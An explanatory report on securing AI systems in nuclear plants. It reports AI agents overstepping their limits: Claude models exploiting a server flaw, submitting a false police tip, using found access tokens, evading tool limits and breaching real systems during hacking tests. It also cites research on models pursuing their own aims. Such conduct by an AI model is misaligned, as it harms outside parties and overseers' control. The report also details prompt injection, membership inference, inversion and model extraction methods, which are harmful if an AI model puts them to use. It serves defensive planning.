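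The manual would pass the usual checks. It comes from the real supplier, and its digital signature is valid because the supplier signed the file with the sentence already in it. A virus scanner would find no harmful code. A data diode makes no difference if the assistant runs on the office network, and staff who carry manuals into the protected levels are allowed to. Access controls would not block this, since the engineer is allowed to use the assistant and the assistant is allowed to read manuals, and the log would show an ordinary question and answer.

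*Prompt Injection and Adversarial Inputs*, an online note about AI in nuclear plants, recommends cryptographic checks on every document the AI retrieves. These would stop someone from altering a manual after delivery, but would not stop someone at the supplier from altering it beforehand. The note also points out that the American cybersecurity rules were not written for attacks in natural language. This criticism is fair for the detailed controls, but less so for 10 CFR 73.54 itself, which is much more general.

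A person could catch the omission at several points. Whoever reviews new manuals might question a sentence of advice about summaries, if it is visible on the page. An engineer who opens the original chapter beside the summary will see the caution, so it helps if the assistant links each answer to its sources. A supervisor or technician may already know about the grease. But anyone who reads only the summary sees seven correct steps and has little reason to suspect something is missing. A second language model that checks the summary against the manual would also process the added sentence and might follow it. Ordinary code would be more dependable, since it could copy every paragraph headed "Caution" from the retrieved passages into the answer, whatever the model writes.

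### How often such attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, which closely resembles the case of the supplier's manual, a marketing e-mail contains instructions to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its answer.

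By this measure, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures would be higher if success did not require concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on its answer.

A success rate of 0.5 percent is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But the chance varied a lot with the task. All the successes against Claude Opus 4.5 in the main results came from 13 of the 37 scenarios.

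The contestants could also see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that someone at a supplier would probably lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks rather than as estimates of real-world success. The models date from 2025, and at least one successor resisted attacks better. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

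In the replay, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while attacks taken from the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A plant that buys two assistants from different companies therefore can't assume that they will fail independently. It also can't judge a model's resistance to attack from its general ability, since the models' scores on a difficult science test had no statistically significant relation to their resistance.

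Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 of the many defences developers have proposed against attackers who adapted to each one. Some of the 12 were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

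One defence marks the trusted parts of the prompt, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded against these defences as rarely as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model that its developers had trained on known attacks, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2 to 96 percent. They also got past three of four filters more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth 71 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

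These numbers measure something different from the competition's 0.5 percent, so the two don't conflict. Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt, including people's clumsy first ones. Nasr and colleagues mostly measured whether an attacker who could try repeatedly, and often see how the defence responded, eventually found a text that worked. The competition figure is a closer match for someone who can slip one sentence into one manual, while the figures from Nasr and colleagues are a closer match for a contractor with a copy of the assistant to practise on.

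### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

In the grease example, a person had to act on the assistant's answer, but an agent can act on its own. Its model writes a request for a tool, such as the program that opens work orders, and ordinary code carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt. The code can check whether the agent's account has permission to open a work order, but not whether the request was prompted by the engineer or by a sentence in a manual.

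Each permission therefore increases the harm a single wrong answer can cause. If the agent can open work orders, the list without the caution may go straight to the technician. If it can also close them, it may mark unfinished work as complete. If it has access to e-mail, it could send plant documents to an outsider.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer permissions gets it to use its own on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no such fix is available, and advises designers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the agent has. If a plant could not tolerate that, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

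David C also passes on a rule from software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from an outside party, it should have only the permissions that party would have. An agent that has read the supplier's manual could no longer open a work order, because the plant would never let the supplier do so. The rule works whatever the manual says, but it removes much of the reason for having an agent, whose job is largely to read other people's documents and act on them.

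A common compromise is for the agent to draft an action and a person to approve it. Case Lackner and Zarka consider such human checks essential but warn that they may be imperfect when a response has to be fast. The checks probably also get weaker with repetition, since someone who has approved 80 sound drafts in a day may hardly read the next one. Where the consequences would be most serious, Case Lackner and Zarka recommend giving digital systems no way to affect fundamental safety functions. An agent's mistake could then still cost money or damage equipment, but it could not disable reactor cooling.

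### Unwanted actions without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its permissions without being attacked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that required an access token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

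In July, Anthropic had a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and any destructive submission, but they did not ban submitting forms in general. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic did not discover it until ten weeks later. The company thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

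A work order is also a form, and a plant that gives an agent a list of forbidden actions may leave the same kind of gap. A list of permitted actions is safer because ordinary code can block everything else.

Some of the other cases look more like break-ins. In one that Bot Mutiny describes, Claude Mythos 5 found valid access tokens in the settings file of a local government's online property map and used them to query the map's server directly. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task. At a plant, an agent compiling a list of overdue inspections might lack access to one database, find a technician's password in an old script and use it. The log would then record a valid login by the technician.

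More serious incidents occurred in tests of the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access.

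Those rates should not be applied to a maintenance agent. The models had been told to hack something, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. When Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, it found no cases as severe as the four it already knew about. (That isn't a rate either, since the search covered many kinds of test and a model without internet access could not have caused such an incident.)

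In the four incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A plant engineer who tells an agent that it is working on a training copy of a system should therefore make sure the agent can't reach the real system.

Anthropic has since added a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. The program blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also built tools that, in tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. But Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely much on success against known examples. Anthropic's decision to turn off live internet access for its internal evaluations is a stronger measure because it does not depend on recognising bad behaviour.

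### How far an agent resembles an insider

Nuclear facilities already plan for people who misuse legitimate access. An agent also works behind the outer defences with a valid account. If it follows an instruction planted by an attacker, it resembles an employee whom an outsider has tricked, and the IAEA already counts such employees as insiders. Several of the usual precautions apply with little change. A plant can limit the agent's account to what its task requires, separate the power to request a job from the power to approve it, and record every action.

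Other precautions rely on human motives and do not carry over. A credit check looks for debts that might tempt someone, and a psychological assessment looks for signs that a person is unreliable. In its four hacking incidents, Anthropic found "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. These models went too far in doing what they had been asked to do, whereas a disloyal employee works against the employer. Colleagues may also notice when someone they have known for years behaves differently, but an agent can change overnight under the same account when its vendor updates the model.

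Requiring two people to do sensitive work together also protects less when agents replace both of them. The rule works because two employees are unlikely to be corrupt, or wrong, in the same way at the same time. Two copies of one model have the same weaknesses, and the competition showed that models from different companies share many of them.

The difference in motives isn't absolute. Treutlein and colleagues describe test cases in which models went against a user's instructions to pursue their own aims, such as protecting another model or steering a human co-worker. Researchers design such cases to provoke this behaviour, so the cases show that it can happen but not how often it would happen at a plant.

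An agent is easier to vet than an employee in one respect, because a tester can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it exceeds its authority.

### Telling an error from an attack

The caution about grease could also have gone missing without an attack. The model may have left it out when shortening the text. Or the program that split the manual into passages may have put the steps in one passage and the caution in the next, and the search may have found only the steps. Because the model produces likely text whether or not it has all the facts, the summary would read just as smoothly in either case, and its confident tone is not evidence that it is complete.

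Plants can plan for errors that occur at a measured rate, as they do for valves that stick. If the assistant omits a caution from 2 percent of its summaries, and an independent reviewer misses 5 percent of those omissions, about 0.1 percent of all summaries get through with a caution missing. These rates don't apply to an attack, because the attacker can choose which manual and which caution to target, and may know what the reviewer normally looks for.

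To find out why a caution is missing, an investigator can repeat the engineer's question with and without the suspicious sentence. If the caution is absent from 19 of 20 summaries with the sentence and from 1 of 20 without it, the sentence is almost certainly the cause. This test needs the exact prompt and the same version of the model, so the plant has to keep both. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and its use of tools. Failed tool requests deserve particular attention, because an attacker will probably need several tries.

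Even a clear result does not prove that anyone meant harm. A technical writer at the supplier may have added the sentence as a note to colleagues who prepare short versions of the manual. The assistant would respond to that note as it would to an attack, so the investigator would have to ask the supplier who wrote it and why.

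## What sensitive information can a model give away?

A model can also cause harm by giving a correct answer. If it was trained on secrets, its answer may disclose some of them to someone not authorised to read the originals.

### From files to parameters

Conventional protection depends on knowing where a secret is stored. For example, when a plant's guard roster is a file on a server, the server controls who can open it, encryption makes a stolen copy unreadable without the key, and a log records everyone who opens it.

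Training loosens the tie between a secret and its location, because every training record shifts the parameters a little. Take a very simple model that gives the average of its records as a pump's normal temperature. With 20 records, its answer is 50 degrees. The engineers add one record and retrain, and the answer becomes 51. Anyone who saw both answers and knows how many records there were can calculate the new one:

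21 × 51 − 20 × 50 = 71 degrees

A user can sometimes learn about a record without opening the archive that holds it, by asking a model two permitted questions and subtracting one answer from the other. The log shows only two ordinary questions, and the access system checks whether the user may query the model, but not which records shaped the answer. Subtraction this simple doesn't work on a large model, which blends far too many records, so attackers need other methods.

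How much a leak matters depends on the data the model was trained on. El-Khatib and Madani name operating rhythms, reactor load profiles and patterns of equipment wear as information that a nuclear plant's models could reveal. A model trained on security arrangements or export-controlled design data could reveal those too. Some of this information is already public, such as an American reactor's daily power level, but a list of the reactor's most worn pumps would be useful to a saboteur. The amended international convention on physical protection calls on states to protect any information whose disclosure could compromise the protection of nuclear material or facilities. That wording is broad enough to cover a model's parameters as well as files.

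### Was this record in the training data?

Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on than on new ones. Membership inference uses this difference to test whether a particular record was in the training data. In the original method, which Shokri and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker trains several imitations of the target model on data they choose. The attacker knows which records each imitation was trained on, so they can learn to recognise how a model behaves differently on those records than on new ones.

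The attacker must already have the record, and learns only whether the model was trained on it. That can still be useful. For example, someone who has bought a supposedly stolen security plan could check that it is genuine by testing whether the plant's document assistant was trained on it.

The experiments closest to plant monitoring are in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks on models that predict the next values of a signal. Some models were trained on the brain recordings of 20 people, others on the electricity use of 20 households. When applied to a person's recordings as a whole, the best attacks on one type of model identified everyone in the training data with no false alarms. Households were harder to identify from their electricity use, probably because daily routines are so similar.

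Many weak clues from one source add up. If each record multiplies the odds that the source was in the training data by 1.05, 200 independent records multiply them by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. In practice, successive readings overlap, so the real gain is smaller. The attackers had all of a person's records and knew how the developers had trained the model, and each test included only 20 people outside the training data who could have caused a false alarm. But the risk grew as the number of sources shrank, and a pump model built from the records of a few plants would have very few.

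For language models, the main danger comes from fine-tuning. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to calibrate one of the strongest known attacks. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 against models trained on their text only once, as is common in pretraining. Training a small model on half as much text, but with two passes over it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

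Fine-tuning often trains a model on the same small dataset several times. In one test, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) identified 66 percent of the training passages after three passes, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the passages the model had not been trained on. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that a different method, tested on a larger model and other data, identified only 12 percent at the same false alarm rate, so neither result can be taken as a general measure of the risk.

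### What did the training data look like?

Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data. In the version that Fredrikson and colleagues published in 2015, the attacker starts with an arbitrary input and adjusts it step by step to make the model more confident of a chosen answer:

maximise *f*ᵧ(*x*) over *x*

Here *f*ᵧ(*x*) is the model's confidence that input *x* belongs to class *y*. This resembles the search for an evasion attack, but without a limit on the size of the change. The result is an input that the model scores as a strong example of the class. For the pump model, that input describes an extremely hot, violently vibrating pump, which reveals nothing secret. For a face recognition system at a gate, where each class is one employee, it may be a recognisable portrait of that employee. A model of one reactor's normal operation is closer to the face recognition system,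 because "normal" there means how that particular reactor runs.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that inversion has spread from images to text and time series, but its reported success rates can be overstated. Researchers usually count a reconstructed face as a success if a second model, trained on the same private photographs, recognises it. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) instead used a general-purpose AI model to judge whether the reconstruction and real photographs showed the same person. In one case, the success rate fell from 91 to 28 percent, and it stayed below 80 percent in all 27 set-ups. Many of the reconstructions were adversarial examples, which the attacked model and the second model both recognised even though they resembled no one.

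How much a model gives away also depends on its architecture. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, built a test for military image classifiers, which an enemy might capture. Of three common designs trained for the same task, one consistently fell into their high-risk band and another into the low one. They also scored how well an outsider could work out what the model was for. That could matter for an image classifier used with cameras at a plant's fence, because its categories show what the guards are looking for.

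Plants that want to pool their experience without sharing records can use federated learning, where each plant trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a central server. This does not fully protect the records, because the changes depend on them. *TS-Inverse* (2025) reconstructs energy-use data from such changes, with two to ten times less error than earlier methods on several types of forecasting model.

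### Repeating the training text

A language model may also reproduce passages from its training text. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training text and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in 2025 to recover whole books from four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 77 percent of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70 percent, without the researchers trying to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 96 percent after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, but GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most of the other experiments recovered less than 10 percent of a book.

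A famous novel appears many times on the web, while a maintenance manual may appear once in a plant's archive, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much of the manual a model could reveal. They do show that safeguards added after training leave the text in the model's parameters. Larger models also tend to retain more text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that researchers could extract about 1 percent of passages in *The Great Gatsby* from the smallest version of Llama 2 and 21 percent from the largest.

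A filter that blocks exact copies would miss some of this. For one passage in that study, the model had no measurable chance of producing the exact words but an 86 percent chance of producing them with at most a few small edits. A model that changes two words of a secret procedure has still disclosed it. A plant also can't infer from a good result on membership inference that its model won't repeat text, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two.

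The document assistant can disclose text it was never trained on, because its search program puts passages into the prompt. If the program searches with its own broad permissions instead of the user's, any user can get a summary of a restricted file. An outsider might get the same result by planting an instruction in a document the assistant reads.

### Copying the model

Model extraction aims at the model itself. Suppose the earlier alarm with 100 readings reports its total, now with a constant *b* added:

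total = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀ + *b*

An attacker who knows none of the weights can first send 100 zeros, which returns *b*. Setting the first reading to 1 and the rest to 0 returns *w*₁ + *b*, and subtracting *b* gives *w*₁. Repeating this for each reading recovers every weight, using 101 queries in total. Other inputs also work if none of the resulting equations follows from the others, because 101 such equations have exactly one solution for the 101 unknowns. With only 100 equations, infinitely many sets of weights would fit.

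If the model reports a probability *p*, as the pump model does, the score is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on models they had set up on commercial services. They copied one hosted by Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

The attacker needs precise answers to calculate the weights accurately. If the pump model rounds its answers to whole percentages, it returns 4 percent for two zeros and 6 percent for a vibration of 1, and the attacker would calculate a vibration weight of 0.43 instead of 0.6. But a query with a vibration of 10 brings the estimate to 0.59, so rounding slows but does not stop an attacker who can choose the inputs.

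Large models are harder to copy because they combine many small formulas. In a common type of neural network, each formula passes on its result only if that result is positive, so the whole network behaves like one linear formula until some part switches on or off, and then like another. An attacker has to locate these switching points and work through the layers in order, and errors in early layers spoil the later ones. Some parts almost never switch, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that exposing them can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's depth. The known methods also depend on high-precision arithmetic, usually 64-bit, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), while large models often use numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

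Researchers are getting better at copying models from their outputs, though their methods are still limited. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied trained networks that revealed only a label, such as "cat" or "dog". The copies agreed with the originals on over 98 percent of random inputs. But these networks had only 16 units in each of their four or six hidden layers, and the attackers knew the architecture and could send any input.

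Many attackers don't need the exact weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that one model can match another's answers on a test set without having the same parameters, so an attacker can train an approximate copy on the original's answers. The attacker can then study the copy in private, without query limits or logs, to prepare an evasion attack or look for traces of the training data.

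### Secrets assembled from harmless documents

A model can also disclose a secret that isn't in any of its documents. Suppose a purchase order lists 12 new cameras, a contractor's calendar shows work on the north fence from 11 to 15 May, and a notice asks for two extra guards that week. Nobody would restrict any one of these documents, but a model that reads all three could infer that the cameras on the north fence will probably be off for five days and that two guards will stand in for them.

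Spies and journalists have always combined sources this way, but they had to know which papers to look for. An assistant with access to the whole archive may find all three while answering one question. The plant can't review every combination in advance, since 1,000 documents make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Case Lackner and Zarka therefore advise plants to protect even routine procurement and administrative data, and to make staff aware of how much it can reveal.

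### What cloud processing adds

If the assistant runs on an outside company's computers, each question leaves the plant along with the passages retrieved to answer it. Encryption protects this text in transit, but the provider's computers normally have to decrypt it to run the model. Whether the text stays confidential then depends on how the provider stores its logs, which of its staff can read them, and whether it trains new models on customers' text. A data diode doesn't stop the text from leaving, because it is designed to let data out.

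The text may also cross a border. Under data sovereignty, data are subject to the laws of the country where they originated, and sending them to a server abroad can make them subject to that country's laws too. Sending export-controlled design data to a foreign server may itself count as an export. Case Lackner and Zarka advise operators to check whether they may legally give data to a cloud service before they choose one. El-Khatib and Madani note that it is often unclear who has the rights to readings from networked sensors, or to what a model produces from them.

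Some disclosure happens without any decision by the plant. An engineer who pastes a fault report into a public chatbot has disclosed it to the provider, regardless of how the chatbot responds. Case Lackner and Zarka cite a January 2025 survey in which business leaders thought that 4 percent of employees used generative AI for at least 30 percent of their daily work. Based on the employees' own answers, the share was about three times as high.

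### Limiting the leaks, and what it costs

**Restricting queries.** With a limit of 20 queries a day, copying the 100-weight alarm takes six days instead of a few seconds, and someone may notice the odd inputs. The limit does little against a single question that draws out a secret passage of text, and a strict limit hinders legitimate users. A plant can also show only the model's answer and not its confidence, which *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) recommends as a defense against inversion. Tramèr and colleagues found that copying some models took up to 100 times as many queries when confidence was hidden. But the maintenance planner would no longer see whether a pump's chance of failure was 55 or 95 percent.

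**Differential privacy.** This method limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *T* be the training process, *D* a dataset, and *D*′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. For every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*T*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*T*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The *ε* here is a privacy setting, unrelated to the size of an evasion attack. At *ε* = 1, no membership test with a 1 percent false alarm rate can identify more than 2.7 percent of the training records. Developers enforce this limit by capping each record's influence on a training step and adding random noise.

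The noise added by differential privacy makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, and a plant with 20 recorded pump failures needs the model to learn from each one. The privacy guarantee also weakens for groups of records. At *ε* = 0.1, one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of 1.1, but 100 records from the same plant can change it by a factor of about 22,000. A habit that appears in thousands of records, such as how often a plant tests its backup generators, gets practically no protection. Differential privacy also doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

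An easier measure for language models is to train only a small set of added parameters and leave the base model's parameters unchanged, a method called LoRA. Ilić and colleagues detected 99 percent of the training passages in a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model, but 18 percent in one fine-tuned with LoRA. However, LoRA offers no guarantee against a better attack.

**Separate models.** A plant can train one model for each clearance level, using only documents that all its users may read, so anything the model repeats is something they could have read anyway. The plant must then train, test and update several models, each with less data, and users can still combine documents within a level. It also has to label its data correctly first, and El-Khatib and Madani report that the industry has no accepted way to track how data from networked sensors are used. For the document assistant, a simpler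 choice is to leave restricted documents out of training and have the search program retrieve them with the user's own permissions. The plant can then withdraw a document by deleting the file, without retraining the model.

**Local hosting.** Running an open-weight model on the plant's own servers keeps questions and documents away from a cloud provider. The plant has to buy the hardware and find people to maintain it, and it may have to accept a less capable model. Authorised users can still extract the same information from the model, and insiders may be able to copy its parameter file. Anyone with a copy can run inversion with full access and no query limit, so the file needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive record used to train the model.

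## Which established security measures still work, and which do not?

Ordinary computer security can protect a model's parameter file about as well as it protects any other file. It is less effective when the model gives a wrong answer even though the file, the code and the user accounts are all in order. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) starts from the position that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems, but that these systems also face AI-specific attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance for operators of critical infrastructure with other US agencies and partners from six other countries.

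### Keeping out intruders and altered files

Network isolation protects a model well against outsiders, because someone who can't reach the model can't overwrite its parameters or send the trial queries that many evasion and extraction attacks need. A data diode also limits the damage a compromised model can do. An attacker who took control of the pump model could mislead the maintenance planner but couldn't send a command back through the diode to a pump. CISA prefers this arrangement, in which the plant pushes data out to the model without giving it a standing connection back into the OT network.

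Isolation does not stop corrupted data that arrive by an approved route, such as forged readings that pass through a data diode or a poisoned model that staff carry in. To catch some of these, the plant has to check the contents of each delivery as well as its source, for instance by comparing new training records with operating logs for the same dates.

Access control determines who may edit the training archive, replace the parameter file or query the model. It does not stop someone authorized to enter records from entering a false one. Sample and Eggers (2020) observed in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* that the usual protections suit data from trusted people, but nothing verifies the data themselves. They proposed storing each record with its time, a description and the conditions under which it arose. A record of heavy vibration at full load would then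 look wrong if the pump was disassembled in the workshop that day. An attacker who knows the plant could still invent conditions that fit.

A digital signature proves that a file has not changed since the supplier signed it. This is especially useful for a model, because nobody can spot an altered parameter by reading the file. If someone changes the −3.3 in the two-input pump model to −4.8, the worn pump's rating falls from 82 to 50 percent, but the file no longer passes the signature check.

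Like other purchasing checks, a valid signature does not prove that the supplier trained the model honestly or that the training data was free of tampering. A buyer could also ask for the training data and program, have another team repeat the training, and compare how the two models behave. This is practical for a pump model but far too expensive for a large language model. It would also miss any poisoning in the data, because both models would learn from it.

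Malware scanners look for malicious program code. Scanning model files is worthwhile because some formats can carry code that runs when a user opens the file. But a model's parameters are only numbers, and no catalogue lists the combinations that form a backdoor. The nearest substitutes for scanning are testing the model's behaviour and searching for triggers, but a well-hidden backdoor can escape both. Scanners also have no code to detect in the sentence someone added to the supplier's manual, because it is ordinary English.

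### Finding, fixing and recovering

Plants still have to patch the libraries and operating systems that run a model. To correct an error in what the model has learned, engineers have to retrain it, which can also change its answers in other cases. Suppose the model gives a 43 percent chance of failure to a pump with a vibration of 5 and a bearing at its usual temperature, and the pump then fails. Retraining raises the vibration weight from 0.6 to 0.7, which would have put that pump at 55 percent. It also raises the estimate for a healthy pump, with a vibration of 4.5 and a bearing 1 degree warmer than usual, from 43 to 54 percent. A planner who opens every pump above 50 percent will now open the healthy one. Engineers therefore have to repeat the whole set of tests after each retraining, including those for cases that worked before.

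An ordinary security log records logins, connections and changed files. After an evasion attack, it would look normal, because the right program read the right data and produced an answer. CISA advises operators to log the model's inputs and outputs too, and to identify the AI system in the log separately from users and machines. If technicians also record what they find each time they open a pump, engineers could compare those findings with the model's ratings and notice, for example, that it rated six worn pumps as healthy in one month instead of the usual one. Some harm may have occurred by then, and the log itself will need protection because it contains sensitive plant data.

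Redundancy relies on failures being independent. If two independent checks each miss 2 percent of faults, both miss only 0.04 percent. Two identical copies of a model still miss 2 percent because they miss the same faults, and readings that cause an error in one copy will cause the same error in the other. The second copy helps only if the first one's server breaks down.

Recovery from backup works well when someone has tampered with a model's files. It doesn't help against forged live readings, which leave the model undamaged. After data poisoning, the backup may also be poisoned. If false records entered the archive in March and engineers discover them in November, every model trained in between is suspect. Sample and Eggers saw limited opportunity for recovery once a model has learned incorrect patterns from labelled examples. A plant that keeps dated copies of both its training data and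 its models can remove the bad records and retrain, if it can work out when the poisoning began.

| Measure | Still works against | Misses in a model | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Remote queries and tampering | False data that arrive by approved routes | Checks on the content of deliveries |
| Access control | Changes by people without permission | False records from people with permission | Records of origin, compared with other plant data |
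| File signatures | Changes made after signing | Poisoned or dishonest training before signing | Repeated training, tests of behaviour |
| Malware scanning | Malicious code in the model's files | Backdoors in parameters, instructions in text | Searches for triggers |
| Patching | Known flaws in the surrounding software | Errors the model has learned | Retraining and a full retest |
| Logging | Intrusions that leave traces in accounts or files | Wrong answers to ordinary queries | Logs of inputs, outputs and later findings |
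| Redundancy | Hardware faults | Errors that identical models share | Different models and separate measurements |
| Recovery from backup | Damage to files | Poison older than the backup, forged live readings | Dated training data, a way to work without the model |

### Training a model against attacks

Adversarial training makes attacks part of the training process. For each example, the program first searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed example:

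minimise, over *θ*, the average of [ max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* ]

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, and the bracketed term is the evasion attack defined earlier. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly ten times as much computation. The model also learns to resist only the kind and size of change used in the search.

The larger drawback is usually lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the most robust model correctly classified 78.8 percent of unaltered images and 62.1 percent under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. Among models with identical architectures, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 4 to 14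 percentage points, depending on the image collection and type of attack. The classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

Whether hardening a model is worth the lost accuracy on normal cases depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary model is right in 97 percent of normal cases and 10 percent of attacked ones, while a hardened model is right in 90 and 70 percent. The hardened model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 10 percent of all cases are attacks. It is hard to imagine attacks on the pump model being that frequent. Hardening may still be worthwhile for a classifier that monitors the fence cameras, because one missed intruder could matter far more than many false alarms about deer.

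### Checking the readings

Checking inputs takes fewer resources. A program can reject readings that are outside their normal range, change too quickly or don't fit the other readings. But a strict limit soon causes false alarms. With 100 independent readings that follow a bell curve, a rule that rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the average will reject at least one genuine reading in 24 percent of scans. A limit of four standard deviations reduces that to less than 1 percent but lets an attacker change readings by more without being caught. Neither limit would normally catch the attack on the toy alarm, which shifted each reading by only 0.05.

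A physics-based check gives the attacker an extra condition to satisfy. *PIA* (2026) describes the general method as comparing readings with a system model's predictions and raising an alarm when the difference exceeds a bound. For example, if 5 litres per second flow into a tank and 3 flow out, the tank must hold 120 litres more after a minute. If the level sensor shows a gain of only 40 litres, 80 are missing, more than ordinary instrument error can explain. An attacker cannot change this rule by poisoning training data, because it comes from the conservation of mass.

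*BALLAST* (2026) defends industrial control systems by combining a rule of this kind with a learned digital twin. If the twin and the sensors agree but the mass balance fails, someone has manipulated the readings in a way the twin has learned to accept. If they disagree while the balance holds, the twin is wrong. In tests where attackers poisoned 10 percent of the data, the defence reduced the share of attacks that led the twin to approve an unsafe action from 78.5 to 12.1 percent.

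The defence does not cover an attacker who knows the balance equation and forges several readings to match. In the tank example, lowering the inflow reading from 5 to 3.67 litres per second would account for the missing water. The researchers exclude this case because the attacker would need full access to the stored data and control logic. An insider at a plant might have that access, so it helps if at least one instrument sends its readings by a separate route. Many useful quantities also have no simple balance equation. For example, a bearing may be hot because of wear, poor lubrication or a warm room.

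Operators can also check how closely the plant and its digital twin match over time. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, argue that operators cannot assume a twin remains accurate during an attack. Their detector learns how closely the two normally match and looks for lasting departures. They tested it on three industrial datasets, including cases where the twin's clock had drifted or the twin had lost some data.

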